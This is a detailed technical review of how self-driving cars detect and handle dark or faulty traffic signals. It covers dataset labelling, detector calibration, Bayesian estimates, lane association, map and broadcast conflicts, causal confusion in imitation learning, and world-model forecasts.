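Some datasets make dark signals seem more common than they are. In the Bosch dataset, 726 of 10,756 signals in the training images (6.75 percent) and 449 of 13,493 in the test images (3.3 percent) are labelled "off", according to Dataset Ninja, a site that catalogues datasets. Many of these lamps were lit, but the Bosch team labelled a signal "off" whenever a mismatch between the camera and the lamp's pulsing made it look dark.

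*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of street datasets, reports that in DriveU, a dataset from 11 German cities, 7.5 percent of the 292,245 labelled signals (roughly 22,000) are marked "off" and 27.2 percent "unknown". However, the images also include pedestrian and tram signals, and the "off" label doesn't distinguish a power failure from a signal that someone switched off on purpose. According to the survey, so many "unknown" and "off" labels may bias detectors towards those categories.

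Researchers often remove these labels before training. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), for example, kept only DriveU signals that were not "off". This is reasonable if the goal is to read working signals, but the detector never learns what an unlit one looks like.

Few scores for detecting dark signals have been published. Bosch lists two detectors with a separate score for each signal state. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds most signals with few false alarms. Both detectors scored 0.00 on "off", compared with 0.68 and 0.71 on green. The detectors are old, and their developers reported the scores themselves. The labels may also have lowered the "off" scores, since many of the signals labelled "off" were working.

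Polley and colleagues tested newer detectors on the DriveU dataset, keeping "off" as one of 20 classes. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 0.61 across those classes. The main results include separate scores for red, yellow and green circles but not for "off", so a detector could fail on every dark signal without much effect on the figures. On the Bosch and LISA datasets, most of the detectors scored up to 0.95 on validation images used during development but no more than about 0.65 on test images held back until the end. High scores in older papers may therefore partly reflect how the researchers divided their data.

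*aUToLights* used 806 training examples of a flashing arrow's dark phase but had none in its test set, where the lit and dark phases were both labelled as one flashing state. This was the right way to test whether the tracker recognised flashing, but it couldn't show whether the system would recognise a signal that stayed dark.

Developers can get more examples by generating synthetic images. *TL-GAN* (2022) describes a generator that creates images of signals in a chosen colour, then switches the lamps on and off to form flashing sequences. The background stays similar throughout each sequence, as it does in real footage. A generator can supply as many flashing signals as a developer wants, but their usefulness depends on whether the unlit lamps look like real ones in rain, at dusk and when only 7 pixels wide.

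Even when signals are working, a model can be accurate overall and still make dangerous errors. The best model in *One Perception, All Maneuvers* correctly classified whether a movement had permission to go in 93.6 percent of cases, but it classified 13.7 percent of the movements that should have stopped as permitted. Another model, ResNet-101, was more accurate overall than ViT-B/16 but made this error more often, at 22.1 percent against 16.1 percent. These scores come from single images, so a system that combined frames might do better.

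### Why an unlit signal is usually a working one

If a car watches a mapped signal for two seconds and detects no lit lamp, the probability that the signal is dark depends on how often this happens at dark signals, how often it happens at working ones, and how common dark signals are.

For illustration, say that one approach in 10,000 meets a dark signal. "No lit lamp for two seconds" occurs in 99 percent of those cases and in 0.5 percent of all others, because of glare, branches, lorries and map errors. Bayes' rule then gives

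P(dark | no lit lamp) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percent. A fleet that crossed 100,000 signals a day would get this reading at about 10 dark signals and 500 working ones. If its cars treated every such reading as an all-way stop, nearly all of the resulting manoeuvres would take place at signals that were working, some of them red.

Now suppose the car is in a known outage area where half the signals are dark. The same reading from the same camera gives

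P(dark | no lit lamp) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.005) ≈ 0.995

or about 99.5 percent. The only change is what the car knew before it looked.

A better camera would make much less difference. If it cut misleading readings tenfold, to 0.05 percent, the probability on an ordinary day would rise only to about 17 percent. To reach 99 percent, a working signal would have to look dark no more than about once in a million approaches, and a sharper lens can't prevent misleading readings when a parked lorry blocks the view. In the outage area, a camera with ten times the original rate of misleading readings would still give about 95 percent.

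Extra frames from the same place don't solve the problem either. Twenty frames count as twenty pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent, and a branch that hides the signal in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Moving closer helps more, because the angle changes and the branch may no longer block the view.

The car can also use evidence from its surroundings. If the previous signal was dark, the starting probability might rise to 10 percent (again illustrative), and the same reading would then give a probability of about 96 percent that this signal is dark too. Unlit street lamps and shop windows at night also suggest a power cut. The car could also use a fleet-wide map of blackout regions, which Waymo now marks for its cars, or receive the signal's state directly from its controller.

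Even with context, a car can mistake a working signal for a dark one. Backup batteries keep some signals running during an outage, and a branch may hide a working red light. If a fleet encountered 7,000 dark signals and 7,000 working ones in a blackout, about 35 of the working ones would look dark at the error rate assumed here. The car therefore still has to check what the cross traffic is doing before it enters the intersection.

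### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A detector's confidence is useful in this calculation only if it matches how often the detector is right. Engineers call a detector *calibrated* if, for example, about 90 percent of the readings it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct. They can check this by grouping test readings by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They can then correct the confidence scores with a simple adjustment learned from separate data.

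Average precision doesn't test this, because it depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If a detector were overconfident in every reading but kept the readings in the same order, its average precision would be unchanged.

A detector calibrated on one mix of signals can also be badly wrong on another. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a dataset like DriveU, where 7.5 percent of signals are off, and gives a signal a 90 percent chance of being dark. On streets where only one signal in 10,000 is dark, the correct probability for the same image would be about 1 percent, assuming that dark and working signals look the same in both places. A detector calibrated on ordinary streets makes the opposite error in a blackout, greatly underestimating the chance that a signal is dark. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the odds for the local rate of dark signals, but they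 need an estimate of that rate.

*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. Polley and colleagues encountered such inputs on the road in Karlsruhe, where some signals showed combinations of arrows and colours that their DriveU detector had not been trained on. Because the detector had no "none of these" option, it classified them as known types, such as a plain circle or a straight arrow.

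This check might catch a signal with red and green lit together, or a housing twisted to an odd angle. It is less suited to catching a dark signal, because the training data may include ordinary signals that look much the same between flashes or because of flicker. It can't detect a stuck red. There is little published evidence on how well the method works for faulty signals.

*Abstention* means that the detector outputs "unknown" when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but leaves more cases unanswered. To choose a threshold, developers need test images in which "unknown" is the right answer, but researchers commonly remove them. Polley and colleagues discarded DriveU signals with unknown states, and *One Perception, All Maneuvers* left out severely ambiguous images. Zhao and colleagues also identify robustness and consistency over time as weaknesses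 of current benchmarks for reading the road. Developers therefore have little basis for judging whether a detector abstains when it should.

The fleet example shows why the threshold can't be based on the camera alone. If cars accepted a "dark" reading only above 99 percent probability, then on an ordinary day they would abstain in all of the roughly 510 cases where they found no lit lamp, including about 500 where the signal was working. That is reasonable if it avoids false goes. But in a blackout, cars that received no outage alert would also abstain at every one of thousands of dark signals, even though their cameras were reading nearly all of them correctly.

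## Matching signals to lanes and checking them against other sources

Signal-to-lane association should stop a car from obeying a green light meant for another lane or another intersection. This mistake is more likely when the car's own signal is dark, because any lit signals in view are then for other traffic.

### Storing the links in a map

In the map-based method, the developer records in advance which signal controls which lane. Google's *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* describes an early version, in which the map stored the 3D positions of more than 4,000 signals and what each one controlled.

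In Autoware's *Category traffic light*, for example, the record for a lane points to a rule, and the rule points to both a signal and a stop line. Once the car knows which lane it is in, it can look up which lamps to obey and where to stop.

Autoware, like Apollo, projects the mapped signals into the camera image. If the car has a route, the software considers only the signals along it. Otherwise it considers any signal within 200 metres that is at a suitable angle to the camera. A separate component compares the lights detected by a neural network with the expected positions and assigns each chosen light the identity of a signal in the map. A mistake in this matching passes a correctly read colour to the wrong lane.

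Newer systems still use maps for this step. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a neural network that combines several video frames and runs at more than 25 frames a second on a small embedded chip, but the system relies on a high-definition map to find the signal for the car's own lane.

Entering the links between signals and lanes by hand is slow and expensive. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (Monninger, Weber and Staab, 2023) instead derives them from recorded traffic, by comparing the colours each signal showed with how vehicles moved. This works for any arrangement of signals and lanes. One of the paper's methods uses statistical tests to reject links.

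As an illustration of such a test, suppose that at most 1 percent of drivers run a red light, and a recording shows 20 vehicles leaving a lane, 5 of them while a certain signal was red. If that signal governed the lane, the chance of seeing 5 or more red-light runners among the 20 would be less than one in 700,000, so the software can reject the link. Lanes where drivers may turn right on red would need separate treatment. Recordings from a blackout would be useless because the drivers aren't responding to any lamp.

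### Learning the links from the scene

A learned model infers the links between signals and lanes from camera images. *OpenLane-V2* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides 2,000 annotated road scenes, with about 72,000 frames, for training and testing such models. The annotations cover the centre line of each lane, the signals, signs and road markings ahead, and which of these govern which lanes. If the data contain no link between a signal and a lane, the signal does not apply to drivers in that lane.

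Under the labelling rules, a signal without an arrow governs lanes where drivers may only go straight on, and one with an arrow governs lanes that go in the arrow's direction. Many visible signals and signs govern no annotated lane. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.71 lanes per signal or sign in the training images from six American cities, so at least 29 percent govern none. In the training images from Boston and Singapore, the share is at least 46 percent. These examples are useful training for a car facing a dark signal, because the model has to learn that a green light in view may be irrelevant. But the labels have no state for a dark signal, only "unknown" for anything whose meaning can't be observed.

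Models still score low on linking lanes to traffic elements. *TopoCurve* (October 2026) reports 33.0 out of 100 on the six-city data and 29.4 on the Boston and Singapore data. TopoNet, a 2023 model, scored 23.8 and 16.7.

For each lane, the model ranks the possible links by confidence, and a correct link adds more to the score when fewer wrong ones are ranked above it. If only one signal applies to a lane and the model ranks a wrong signal first and the right one second, it scores 0.5 for that lane, although a car that followed the top choice would obey the wrong signal. A score of 33 therefore doesn't mean that the model picks the right signal a third of the time. The score probably also falls when the model fails to detect a lane, and *TopoCurve* scores only 33.9 on lane detection.

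The benchmark's headline score inflates the two link scores by taking their square roots before averaging them with two other results, so a link score of 33.0 counts as 57.4. The separate link scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a car will obey the right signal.

*One Perception, All Maneuvers*, from September 2026, describes a model that uses a single front-view image and doesn't reconstruct the lanes. The model predicts a colour and a stop-or-go state for each of four manoeuvres: going straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn. It first summarises the whole scene and extracts the details of each detected light. A separate learned query for each manoeuvre then selects the evidence relevant to it.

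The researchers built their benchmark from OpenLane-V2, with 23,904 frames for training and 5,147 for validation. They excluded signals for adjacent lanes and distant intersections from the answers, so the model has to learn to ignore them. They also tested three methods that use separate steps to work out which signals apply. TLD-READY, the detector from Polley and colleagues, matches the arrows shown on signals to manoeuvres. TopoPoint and One-Stage predict links between lanes and signals, as in OpenLane-V2.

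| Method | Correct stop or go | False go | False stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction for each manoeuvre | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| TLD-READY | 91.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| TopoPoint | 86.8% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| One-Stage | 85.3% | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Always answering "go" (calculated) | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The last row follows from the published error rates, which imply that "stop" was the right answer for about 24 percent of the manoeuvres. A program that never looks at the image scores 76 percent, which makes TopoPoint's 86.8 percent less impressive. TopoPoint also wrongly permitted more than half of the manoeuvres for which "stop" was right.

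The comparison probably favours the new model somewhat, because its developers designed the benchmark and converted the other methods' outputs to fit it. A missing signal also counts as "go", so a method that fails to find a link could give permission by default. Even so, the results suggest that a missing link should not be treated as harmless.

Driving models trained end to end can also use these links. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a filter that identifies the car's lane, keeps only the signals and signs linked to it, and turns them into a short text description for the planner. Adding this text and extra training on signals reduced the average error in the path planned by one model, VAD, from 0.72 to 0.60 metres. The error measures how closely the planned path follows the recorded one, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean that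 the model chose the right signal more often.

### A green light beyond a dark one

Suppose a driverless car is 60 metres from a dark signal, and the signal at the next intersection, 100 metres further on, is green. Both hang directly over the car's lane, above their stop lines and 4 metres higher than the camera. The camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels. (All the numbers in this scene are illustrative.)

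A signal's height above the horizon in the image is its height above the camera times the focal length, divided by its distance. On a flat street, the nearer, dark signal is 133 pixels above the horizon and the green one at the next intersection is 50, so the software can easily tell them apart. If the street climbs 5 metres between the two intersections, the green signal appears 113 pixels above the horizon, only about 20 below the dark one.

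The map-based method could now confuse the two signals. By default, Autoware widens its search to allow for a camera tilt of half a degree either way (about 17 pixels here) and a height error of 25 centimetres either way (about 8 more). The search region for the dark signal would therefore contain the green one. Apollo's documentation also warns that a search region may contain more lights than the software is looking for. If the software took the brightest or clearest light in the region, it would assign the distant green light to the car's own lane.

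Three checks could prevent this:

- **Match all the signals together.** The green light is almost exactly where the map predicts the next intersection's signal. If the software allows each light to match only one mapped signal, the green goes to the next intersection and the car's own signal is left with no lit lamp. This fails if the next signal is missing from the map.
- **Compare the sizes.** A lens 30 centimetres across should be 10 pixels wide at 60 metres, but the distant green is less than 4 pixels wide.
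- **Watch how the light moves.** After the car has driven another 20 metres, its own signal should be 200 pixels above the horizon, while the green is at only 129. The gap has grown from about 20 pixels to about 70. At 30 mph this takes one and a half seconds, and the car still has 40 metres left, enough to brake comfortably.

A learned model could make the same mistake for a different reason. A driver approaching a green light straight ahead can usually go, so the model may have learned to link any such light to its lane. If the filter in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness* received that wrong link, it would give the planner a text description in which a green light controlled the current lane.

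Ignoring the distant green may not help either. Once the model in *One Perception, All Maneuvers* has excluded it, the output is probably "none", which the benchmark counts as "go". The car would then get permission to enter, just as if the model had followed the distant green. The paper reports no test on dark signals, so how often this would happen is unknown.

A map can correct this error. If it lists a signal for the car's lane, the software should change "none" to "unknown" and withhold permission to proceed. A distance check would also help with the false link, because a light about 160 metres away can't govern a stop line 60 metres away. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness* estimates each signal's 3D position from the image and lidar. The estimate wouldn't need to be precise, since even a 30 percent error would still place the green light well beyond the first intersection.

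Researchers have no common way to measure how well a car judges traffic-light relevance, meaning which lights apply to its lane. Zhao and colleagues say this task remains less standardised than lane detection and sign recognition. They list several methods for it, including one that matches lights to a scene graph built from lidar data.

### Lights that aren't signals

The same checks apply to objects that only look like signals. The detector could report a colour with high confidence for lit signal heads carried on a lorry, or for a low yellow moon roughly where a lamp should be.

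A car can reject most objects that look like signals because its map shows no signal at that position. Movement helps it reject the rest. As the car drives from 60 to 40 metres away from a real signal, the signal becomes 50% larger in the image. The moon stays the same size, and so does a signal carried on a lorry travelling at the car's speed. If the lorry stops near an intersection, its signal is harder to reject because it grows in the image as a fixed signal would when the car approaches.

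A self-driving car shouldn't ignore every light that isn't on its map, because portable signals at roadworks aren't mapped and drivers have to obey them. It is safer for the car to stop at an unmapped red light if the light is stationary and faces the car's lane, but not to treat an unmapped green light alone as permission to go. The car will occasionally stop for the lights on a parked lorry as a result, but it won't drive through roadworks against a red light.

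### When the map is out of date

All these uses of the map assume it is current. Zhao and colleagues note that high-definition maps are moving towards online updates and the detection of changes on the street. In principle, cars can do this by reporting any difference between the map and what their sensors detect.

A lit signal that stays in the same unmapped place while several cars pass is good evidence of a new or temporary installation. Finding no lit lamp at a mapped position is much weaker evidence that a signal has been removed, because it may have lost power.

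Suppose the software that updates the map automatically deletes a signal after 20 cars in a row find no lit lamp. During a blackout, 20 cars might pass in an hour, and the software would delete a signal that was still there. When the power came back, the fleet might no longer look for it. Before deleting a signal, the software should therefore have evidence that the housing is gone, such as lidar scans or clear daylight images, preferably from more than one day.

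Changes to the links between signals and lanes are harder to spot. If a city repaints a lane from straight-on to left-turn only, the lane follows a different signal, but every signal may still be where the map shows it. A car that checked only the signals' positions would miss this. The method from Monninger and colleagues could help, because vehicles would start leaving the lane when the left arrow is green. It would need data from enough traffic to be reliable, so the first cars to arrive after the change would have to rely on the new road markings.

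When its sources disagree, the car should follow whichever one requires more caution until the software resolves the difference. If the map shows a signal and the camera finds no lamp, the car shouldn't assume that the city has removed it. If the camera finds a red light that isn't on the map, the car should stop for it.

### What other vehicles reveal

Other drivers can see traffic lights that the car's camera can't, so their movements are useful evidence of what those lights show. This evidence helps most in detecting when a green light is meant for other traffic.

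In the scene above, suppose the car is 95 percent sure that the distant green is its own, and then a vehicle enters the intersection from the side street. Suppose, for illustration, that this would happen during one approach in 200 if the car had a green, but during half of all approaches if its signal was dark. The probability that the green is the car's own then falls from 95 to about 16 percent, so a single vehicle is enough to justify slowing down.

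Traffic moving in the car's own direction is less reliable evidence. The driver ahead may have made the same mistake with the distant green, or may be running the dark signal, and the drivers following that one may be copying the mistake. Five cars in a row might reflect only one driver's judgement, and software that counted them as five independent observations would give them far too much weight.

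What a car can infer from traffic also depends on local law. On a German priority road, traffic can flow steadily whether the signal is dark or green, so the car can't use the flow to tell which it is. In California, the same flow would be better evidence that the signal was lit.

The car shouldn't treat a green reading as confirmed just because no other vehicles are around, as may happen at three in the morning. It should be able to use other drivers' movements as a reason to be more cautious, but not as a reason to enter the intersection when it has no valid signal reading of its own.

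### Signal broadcasts

Some signals also send their state to vehicles by radio. The SAE J2735 standard defines a format for these messages. A broadcast can reach a car even when a lorry or low sun hides the lamps, so it fails for different reasons than a camera does.

Autoware has a component that merges signal colours from the camera and the broadcast. In its strictest mode, it passes on a colour only if the two sources agree. If they disagree or either is missing, it outputs "unknown".

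This would prevent the error with the distant green. If the dark signal's controller has lost power and sends nothing, the camera's mistaken green has no match, so the software outputs "unknown". But the strict mode would also output "unknown" at every working signal that doesn't broadcast. A developer could use it only where the map shows that a signal has a working transmitter.

Autoware leaves this mode off by default. With it off, Autoware chooses between the sources by confidence, or gives the broadcast priority if the developer selects that option. Neither setting seems to offer much protection when there is no broadcast and the camera system misreads the signal with high confidence.

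The matching table covers red, amber, green and unknown, but has no entries for dark or flashing signals. Even if a signal with backup power broadcast that its lamps were off, a car using this table could treat the message only as "unknown". This response is safe at first, but it discards the information the car needs to apply the rule for a dark signal.

Broadcasts can also be out of date. By default, Autoware accepts a broadcast for up to five seconds, compared with one second for a camera reading. If a signal broadcasts green and loses power immediately after, Autoware could still treat the light as green for five seconds. At 30 mph the car travels 67 metres in that time, further than the distance to the stop line in the earlier scene. A shorter limit would reduce this risk but discard more messages on a poor connection.

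A broadcast can also differ from what the lamps show. If it reports the colour the controller has selected, it may still report green when the bulb has failed or a storm has turned the signal head towards another road. Other drivers respond to what they can see, so the car shouldn't assume they have the information in the broadcast.

The car still has to match the broadcast to its lane. Autoware uses its map to find which signal IDs are valid, so an outdated map could undermine both the camera reading and the broadcast. Their agreement is weaker evidence when both depend on the same wrong link in the map.

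Developers can reproduce these conflicts in simulation. TIER IV's *Traffic Lights Architecture* describes a simulator with separate channels for the signal state detected by the camera and the state broadcast by the signal. A tester could, for example, turn off the broadcast while sending the next intersection's green through the camera channel.

### Outage and work-zone feeds

A utility may know which districts have lost power, and a city may know where crews have closed a lane. A data feed with this information can warn a car before the intersection comes into view. It can also make a camera's "dark" reading much more credible, as the earlier calculation for a known outage area showed.

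A car usually can't determine what a particular signal is doing from a power outage feed, because some signals have backup batteries and a blown fuse can darken a single signal in a district with no reported outage. The car should therefore use the feed to adjust its estimate of how likely a signal is to be dark, and still check the signal itself with its camera.

Delay can cause errors at both the start and end of an outage. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet crosses 1,000 dark signals an hour and the feed is 15 minutes late. The cars would cross about 250 of them before the warning arrived, and would be overly cautious at many because they would have less reason to believe the signals were really dark.

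A late notice that the power has returned is more dangerous. In a known outage area, a car that sees no lit lamp can be almost certain that the signal is dark. If all the signals are working again but the feed hasn't changed, seeing no lit lamp probably means that the camera's view is blocked. The car would be just as sure that the signal is dark, and it could pull out against a red light. Each outage notice should therefore expire unless the sender renews it, and a single lit signal nearby should reduce the car's confidence in the notice.

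A blackout may also disrupt the mobile network that carries the feed. A car that receives no updates can't tell whether there is no outage or the connection has failed. Regular messages confirming that the feed is working would let it distinguish the two. Once those messages stop, the car should treat the feed as missing and rely on what it can observe.

Work-zone feeds have similar problems. A crew may start late, pack up early or put the cones one lane over from the plan. After a notice, the car can slow down and look for cones, or the fleet can choose another route. But if the feed lists a lane as open and the car finds a row of cones across it, the cones take precedence.

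### Resolving conflicts

A majority vote among these sources would be unsafe because the map and the broadcast can contain the same wrong link between a signal and a lane, and a line of drivers can all repeat one driver's mistake. The sources also differ in what they can establish, so the rule should give each a different role.

The car should accept a green only if the position, size and movement of the light in its camera reading fit the signal for its own lane. Other current sources can cast doubt on that green, but they can't replace the camera reading. The car should treat a signal as dark only if it has a clear view of the signal, sees no lit lamp, and has some evidence that doesn't depend on that view. The table applies these rules where no officer is directing traffic.

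| Camera reading for the car's own lane | Other evidence | Working conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Nothing contradicts it | Green |
| Green | Cross traffic is entering, or a current broadcast gives red | Unknown |
| Red | Any | Red |
| No lit lamp | Nearby signals are dark, a current outage notice covers the area, or drivers on all sides are taking turns | Dark |
| No lit lamp | A current broadcast gives a colour | Unknown; the signal is probably working |
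| No lit lamp | None | Unknown |
| Red on a signal missing from the map | The signal stands still and faces the lane | Red |
| Green on a signal missing from the map | Any | Unknown |

When two of the other sources disagree, the car should give more weight to the newer, more specific one. For example, if an outage notice covers the district but a broadcast from this signal showed red one second ago, the signal is probably running on a battery. The car should treat the signal's state as unknown, even though the outage notice alone would have supported "dark".

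In the scene with the distant green light, the position and size checks assign that light to the next intersection, which leaves no lit lamp on the car's own signal. If the map were the only other source, the car would classify its signal as "unknown". If drivers on all sides were stopping and taking turns, the car would classify it as "dark" and, in California, follow the all-way-stop rule.

This rule will cause some false stops. Suppose three checks each wrongly contradict a genuine green once in 200 approaches, and their errors are independent. Together they would contradict about 1.5 percent of genuine greens, or roughly 750 a day for a fleet that met 50,000 a day (again illustrative). If the cars braked hard each time, they would endanger the drivers behind. After a single weak contradiction, such as a driver on the side street creeping over the line, a car should therefore ease off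 and check again if it still has room to stop.

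## What end-to-end drivers and world models learn about broken signals

The checks described so far compare separate outputs, such as "no lit lamp" or "cross traffic is entering". An end-to-end driver may not produce these outputs, and it learns to represent "this signal is broken" internally only if doing so helps it predict what the human drivers in its training data did.

### Why copying drivers teaches little about dark signals

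Developers commonly start by training these models through imitation, also called behavioural cloning. The model receives recorded sensor data and predicts what the human driver did next, and training adjusts it to reduce the error. The model can learn to rely on any cue that predicts the driver's action, whether or not the driver was responding to it.

At an intersection, the car ahead is a very good cue for when to go. Suppose, for illustration, that the training data contain a million approaches behind another car, and that a model has learned to go when the car ahead goes. This is wrong in about 20,000 approaches where the light turned red between the two cars, and in 100 approaches to dark signals, where the second driver had to stop at the line and wait for a turn. Learning to read red lights would remove almost all of these 20,100 errors, while learning about dark signals would remove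 at most 0.5 percent of them, so training does little to teach the model about dark signals.

A model that has learned to stop for red can still fail at a dark signal. In most training frames with no lit lamp, the car is not near a signal or has already passed under one, and the driver keeps going. The model may therefore treat a dark signal like an open road.

Now suppose this model is second in line at a dark intersection in California, with its front bumper 7 metres behind that of the car ahead. The first driver stops, takes a turn and pulls away at 2 metres per second squared. The model's car follows one second later with the same acceleration and doesn't stop at the line. The first car clears the 15-metre intersection after about 4.5 seconds, and the driver waiting on the cross street starts to move. By then the model's car is already 5 metres into the intersection, travelling at about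 15 mph. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

The same behaviour would have been correct at a green light. It would also be correct at a dark signal on a German priority road, so a developer who tested the model only on such roads might not notice the shortcut.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies models that treat something that accompanies an action as its cause. In its example, a model's input includes both the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The model can therefore predict braking from the lamp alone. When the model drives, it brakes only after the lamp lights up, which doesn't happen until it brakes.

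That example is hypothetical, but the experiments tested the same idea. The researchers trained pairs of models on identical demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games. One model in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, for example as a small number drawn on the game screen. The previous action often predicts the next one, because a player pressing a button tends to keep pressing it.

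All the models predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to play on their own, the models with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In Pong, the model with the extra information had the lower prediction error but scored worse when playing.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A model that received the car's past positions was better at predicting driving it hadn't been trained on than a model without them. But when the models drove, the one without the history went almost twice as far and averaged 3.4 collisions, compared with 6.5 for the one with it. Collision counts varied a lot, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, lower prediction error didn't guarantee better driving.

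The paper expresses the distinction in terms of interventions. A model trained on recordings learns what drivers did when they saw a given scene. To be robust, it must predict what they would do if someone changed one part of the scene and nothing else. In recordings of a blackout, the traffic signals are dark, the street lights may be out, and drivers are taking turns. A model could learn to respond to any of these.

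As a remedy, the researchers propose training one model that can ignore any subset of its inputs. Three inputs, such as the lamp, the car ahead and the self-driving car's own speed, give 2³ = 8 candidate drivers, one for each subset. The researchers then either let the candidates drive and measure how well they do, or ask an expert about the situations where they disagree most. A dark signal with a moving car ahead is a good example, because a candidate that follows the car and one that relies on the lamp should disagree. If no test includes a dark lamp, though, this search could select a driver that responds perfectly to red and green but has learned nothing about dark signals.

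### What later work adds

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge for newer end-to-end drivers and reviews several remedies. For example, ChauffeurNet randomly removes the car's past motion during training so that the model can't rely on it. RAD trains a model in reconstructed 3D scenes and rewards it for good driving, not only for copying. The paper's own method uses perception results to align the planner's output with its input. *CausalVAD* (2026) applies causal intervention to the same problem.

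These methods can weaken a misleading cue, such as the car's own past motion, but they can't supply examples of dark signals missing from the data. If a developer stopped the model in the earlier example from copying the car ahead, the model would have to rely on whatever it had learned about unlit lamps, and it may have learned to keep driving.

Standard benchmark scores may not show whether a driving model has noticed a dark signal, because models can score well without camera images. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier findings that driving models can achieve competitive results using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions.

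### How a world model forecasts a signal

A world model has a related weakness. It typically compresses recent camera images into a hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises the scene. It predicts the next state from the current one and the car's planned action, then repeats this step to predict the scene several seconds ahead. A decoder can turn each predicted state back into images or object positions.

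A world model keeps the colour of a signal in its hidden state only if doing so reduced prediction error in training. A lamp 7 pixels wide covers about 40 of the two million pixels in a high-definition frame, so getting the lamp wrong barely raises the error of a model scored only on pixels. Remembering the colour reduces error more by helping the model predict when traffic will move, but the relationship between the lamp and the traffic changes when the signal is dark.

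The forecast can then fail in three ways:

- **It invents a lit lamp.** Nearly every signal in the training data was lit, so the model may fill in a colour where the camera saw none.
- **It relights a dark lamp.** The first predicted frame is right, but a colour appears later. If the model had a 1 percent chance of relighting the lamp at each step, the chance that it stayed dark through a six-second forecast at ten steps a second would be 0.99⁶⁰, or only about 55 percent. To keep it dark 99 percent of the time, the chance per step would have to be below about 1 in 6,000.
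- **It continues the usual cycle.** If the power failed while the signal was red, the model may predict a green after the normal interval.

The planner can enter on an imagined green when it should wait, or stay stopped at the line for an imagined red. The imagined cycle can also distort the forecast for other vehicles. If the model predicts that the car's own signal will turn green, it may also predict that cross traffic will stop, even though drivers on the cross street see no signal.

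A world model can correctly predict that a signal will stay dark but still be wrong about the traffic. If its training data includes few examples of drivers taking turns at a dark signal, it may predict that long queues of cars will drive through together, as they would on a green light.

### Tests of signal consistency

*SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed test of signals. The paper presents a world model from Waymo and the University of Texas at Austin that simulates traffic across a large area of a city. The model generates signals and vehicles together, but not camera images. It represents each signal by a position, a state such as red or green, and a value for whether the signal is visible. The researchers trained it on 9.1-second clips from Waymo's motion dataset and ran it for 60 seconds or more.

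The researchers compared how often signals changed from each state to another, such as green to yellow, with real recordings, and did the same for the share of road users breaking signal rules. Both scores measure the difference between the simulated and recorded distributions, and zero means that they are identical. Over 60 seconds, the score for state changes ranged from 0.026 to 0.059, depending on which planner drove the car, and the score for violations was about 0.16. When the researchers extended the simulation to 300 seconds with the model also acting as planner, the state-change score barely changed, but the violation score rose from 0.16 to 0.22, which means that road users' obedience to signals became less realistic.

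A broken signal would barely affect these scores. Tan and colleagues removed every case in which a signal kept the same state from one step to the next, because these cases far outnumbered the changes. At ten steps a second, a signal stuck on red for a minute produces 599 such cases and no changes, so it contributes nothing to the first score.

The dataset also has no label for a dark signal, and "unknown" means the car could locate the signal but not read it. In the recordings, a hidden signal is usually lit when it comes back into view, so a model trained on them has probably learned that unknown signals turn red or green. If a developer entered a dark signal as "unknown", the model would tend to turn it red or green, and the score for state changes could count this as realistic.

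The comparison with an older model, SceneDiffuser, comes closest to showing what happens without signals. That model doesn't generate them, so they disappeared as the simulation continued. In the examples that Tan and colleagues show, its vehicles became stuck, partly because a car had no traffic lights to follow at an intersection. The missing signals weren't the only cause, because the older model also couldn't remove vehicles that should have left the scene. The simulation also differs from a power cut, which leaves the signal housings in place.

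*VectorWorld* (2026) generates lanes marked as red or green along with the vehicles on them. In the examples shown, the colours are consistent across the intersection and the vehicles' positions fit them. According to the paper, a mismatch can look harmless in a single frame and still make a planner brake sharply or merge unsafely. The evidence for consistency is a visual check of selected scenes, and it covers only red and green.

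*Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) includes a check on how signals and signs look in generated video. A model classifies each one as realistic and properly placed, or as distorted or unrealistic. If a world model showed a dark signal as green, the signal could still pass this check because the lamp was sharp and in the right place.

None of these checks includes a dark signal, so they don't show how often world models add or relight a lamp. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving the model a few seconds of real video from a blackout and counting how often a lit signal appears in the forecast. They would also have to check whether the predicted drivers take turns. These errors would also matter when developers use world models to generate test scenes, because a blackout scene could turn back into an intersection with working signals halfway through.

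### Adding the missing state

One remedy is to train the driving model to output the signal's state along with the planned path. Training then penalizes it for labeling a dark signal green, even if the path is right. The labels from Schmalfuss and colleagues would suit this because they include signals that are off. For yellow lights, annotators also record whether the light is on the car's path, whether the car is already in the intersection and whether it could have cleared the intersection safely, which links the light's state to what the car should do.

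Adding explicit signal information made the VAD model's planned paths more accurate, but those tests didn't include dark signals, so they are only indirect evidence that the information would help at one. Even if a model correctly outputs "off", its planner could still follow the car ahead into the intersection unless the developer adds a rule that withholds permission to enter. An engineer could at least see from the output that the model had recognised the signal's state but hadn't used it.

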